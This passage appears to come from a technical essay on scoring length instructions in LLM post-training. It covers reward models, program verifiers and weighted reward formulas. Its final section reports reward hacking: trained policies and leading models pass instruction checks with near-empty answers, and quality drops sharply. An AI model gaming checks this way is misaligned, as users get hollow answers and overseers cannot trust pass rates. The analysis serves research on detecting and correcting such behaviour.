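Malik and colleagues give one figure for all their constraints together. Wen and colleagues have a "numerical" category that includes word limits, but it also covers things like the number of lines in a poem or solutions to a problem. They don't report how many constraints are word limits or how well anything did on those alone. LLM judges generally did better on numerical and format constraints than on style or role-play, which is mildly encouraging for their use on length, but that comparison used the checklist, so it includes no ordinary reward models.

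An older benchmark shows the same gap. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues collected 32 responses to each of a set of prompts from IFEval, whose instructions can be checked by a program. They tested whether reward models scored responses that met the instructions above those that didn't. The reward models, all from 2024 or earlier, were right 54% to 64% of the time, and LLM judges 56% to 58%. A baseline that used only verbosity got 52%. Size again made little difference, with a 340-billion-parameter reward model scoring 63% and a 7-billion-parameter one scoring 64%.

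IFEval contains word limits, but it often combines them with other demands. One item, in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, asks for a summary of at least 300 words with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. A 400-word summary with one comma meets the word limit but fails the item. A reward model that scores a compliant summary higher may be responding to the comma, the highlighting or something else.

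These scores therefore don't show whether stronger reward models follow length instructions. A model that scores 42% on RewardBench 2's set might handle word limits well and the other instructions badly, or the reverse. The benchmarks do show a broader weakness with precise instructions, which extends well beyond small models trained on one dataset.

A direct test would take little compute, because it needs no training. Someone could run a released model such as Skywork-Reward-V2 on pairs of answers that differ mainly in length, and score each pair under an upper length limit, a lower limit, and a limit loose enough that both answers meet it.

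### Counting the words instead

A developer who wants answers of at most 150 words can check the length with a verifier function instead of relying on a reward model. The function splits the response at its spaces, counts the pieces and compares the total with 150. It takes very little compute and gives the same result every time. The reward model is still needed for everything else, so the developer has to decide how to combine the two.

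Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built one such system, called RewardAgent. A language model first reads the prompt and decides which checks it calls for. If the prompt contains constraints that a program could test, such as a length limit or a required keyword, the language model lists them and writes a short Python script for each. When a script crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again. Each working script returns 1 if the response meets its constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Leaving aside a second check for factual accuracy, the final score is

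$$r(x,y)=\lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)+w\,a(x,y),$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the ordinary reward model's score and $a$ is the average of the script results. Peng and colleagues set both weights to 1.

The researchers tested the system on 444 pairs in which one response met all the constraints and the other broke at least one. The ordinary reward model, ArmoRM, was right about 63% of the time. Adding scripts written by GPT-4o mini to check the constraints raised this to 75.5%. When GPT-4o mini scored the responses directly, without scripts, accuracy was only 60.4%, so the gain came from running code rather than from consulting a second model. The gain was largest, from 59.5% to 78.0%, on pairs where the worse response broke just one constraint.

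The remaining errors are partly unavoidable, because some constraints concern style or content, which no simple script can test. *VerIF* (2025) compared programs with LLM judges on the same pairs and found that programs were more accurate on length, format and keywords, while LLM judges were more accurate on style and content. It recommends using each for the constraints where it is more accurate.

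Policies trained with the improved reward model also followed instructions better. Peng and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter policy write eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as preference pairs for DPO. The policy scored 52.7% on IFEval when ArmoRM chose the pairs, and 58.2% when a version of RewardAgent built on open models chose them. Its rating on the general benchmark MT-Bench was about the same (6.1 against 6.0). When the pairs came from other models' responses, the gain on IFEval was only 0.8 points, so the size of the gain may depend heavily on whether the pairs contain the policy's own mistakes.

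Program checks help less across a broad mix of prompts, because many requests contain nothing for a program to check. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that these checks substantially reduced ranking errors on constraints they could test, but added only modestly to average performance.

### Combining a pass-or-fail check with a quality score

The weight on the length check matters. Suppose a reward model that ignores length instructions gives 0.4 to the earlier 31-word handwriting answer, 1.2 to the 70-word one, and −1.0 to a seven-word reply that only offers to help. An answer that obeys the limit gets a bonus of $w$, and one that breaks it gets no bonus.

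| Length instruction | $w$ | 7-word reply | 31-word answer | 70-word answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words or less | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 70 words |
| 50 words or less | 1 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 31 words |
| 50 words or less | 3 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 31 words |
| 50 words or more | 1 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 70 words |
| 80 words or less | 1 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 70 words |

With a weight of 1, the right answer gets the highest combined score under all three instructions, even though the reward model's own scores don't change. Under "80 words or less", all three answers get the bonus, so their ranking depends only on quality. In this same case, the limit still affects how the LIFT-plus reward models compare answers.

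A weight of 0.5 is too small, because the 70-word answer leads by 0.8 on quality and wins despite breaking the limit. Reward-model scores have no common scale, so a weight that works with one model may be far too small for another. A developer can avoid the problem by ranking every answer that passes the length check above every answer that fails, and using the quality score only to rank answers within each group.

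In the row with a weight of 3, that strict rule now ranks the empty reply above the useful 70-word answer. This does no harm in best-of-N selection as long as one candidate is both short enough and good, because that candidate still ranks first, as the 31-word answer does here. In reinforcement learning, however, if the policy hardly ever writes a good answer within the limit, its best-rewarded attempts will often be empty, and training will make empty replies more common.

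A pass-or-fail check also gives a 51-word response and a 500-word response the same score if both are over the limit. If every response that the policy tries is too long, they all get 0, and the check does not favor the shorter ones. A penalty that grows with the number of excess words would favor them, but it would add another setting to tune.

### What a word counter can't settle

Even counting words requires deciding what counts as a word. "Well-known" could be one word or two, and a web address, a bullet symbol or a line of code might count as one word, several or none. These choices rarely matter for answers of 31 and 70 words, but they can decide whether an answer of about 150 words passes. Counting tokens is more convenient during training, but language models differ in how many tokens they split the same text into, and a user who asks for 150 words doesn't mean 150 tokens.

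No program can check a vague request such as "be brief". *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) therefore prompts a language model to write a checking program only when the model is completely sure that the program will be exact. Other requirements go to a judge instead. A developer could translate "brief" into "under 60 words", but the check would then enforce the developer's guess at what the user wanted.

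The system must also find the limit. "Summarise my 500-word essay" mentions a word count but sets no limit, while a limit set early in a conversation may still apply ten messages later. RewardAgent's accuracy on constraint pairs rose from 75.5% to 77.5% when Peng and colleagues made it use the instruction check every time, so its own choice of checks was sometimes wrong. Such mistakes are worse than ordinary noise because a script that checks for "at least 50" when the instruction was "at most 50" will consistently reward the wrong answers.

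Some length limits apply to only part of an answer. Wen and colleagues give the example of a request for ten titles of no more than eight words each. A program can easily count the words, but it first has to find the titles, which may come in a numbered list, in bold type or after an introduction. They conclude that code alone can't reliably check many such constraints.

### Answers that pass and say little

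The most serious problem appears when the verifier is the only source of reward. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* that leading models sometimes pass a check with almost no answer. Given a question on its own, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation that LLM judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which satisfied the verifier but was rated only 2.00.

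Training on the verifier's result encourages this. Yoon and colleagues used reinforcement learning on models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with the share of constraints each response met as the only reward. On Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark, the average pass rate rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the average quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points even on prompts that a model had already passed before training. The models had learned to answer less fully in general, even when they didn't need to do so to pass.

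One remedy is to add a bonus for quality that only passing responses can earn. Yoon and colleagues tried the reward

$$r = v + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[\,v>0 \text{ and } s>\tau\,],$$

where $v$ is the share of constraints met, $s$ is an LLM judge's rating, $\tau$ is that judge's average rating and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The bracketed term is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. An empty answer still gets $v$, but a substantive answer that meets the same constraints gets more.

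Their preferred method replaces the judge with a likelihood. It removes the constraint from the prompt and measures the probability the starting model assigns to the response. "No. 0 1 2 3 4," is a very improbable answer to a request for an explanation. But rewarding high probability alone favors repetitive text, which is easy to predict. They therefore give the bonus only when the likelihood falls within a range. The lower end is the likelihood of the starting model's own answer to the constrained prompt, and the upper end is that of its answer without the constraint. A response above the range gets no reward at all.

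The results for Qwen3-1.7B show each failure clearly:

| Reward used in training | Prompts passed | Quality (1–10) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifier and a bonus for likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Verifier and a bonus within the range | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

Answers shrank to less than a third of their original length with the verifier alone, while with the simple likelihood bonus they more than tripled in length and filled up with repeated phrases. Only the last method kept the original quality, but it improved compliance about a third as much as the verifier alone did.

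When Yoon and colleagues raised the penalty for drifting from the starting model far enough to restore quality to 3.98, the pass rate was only 23.0%, barely above where it started. The judge bonus did better. With an 8-billion-parameter model and a stronger judge, it produced a pass rate of 26.9% and a quality rating of 5.43, compared with 29.8% and 5.23 for the likelihood range. The quality comparison slightly favours the judge bonus because the final ratings used the same prompt as the judge did during training.

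Most of the constraints in these experiments were not word limits, so the figures don't show how much a length check would reduce quality. But an upper limit is unusually easy to satisfy with an empty answer, as the LIFT-plus policies showed, and a policy can meet a 150-word minimum by repeating itself.
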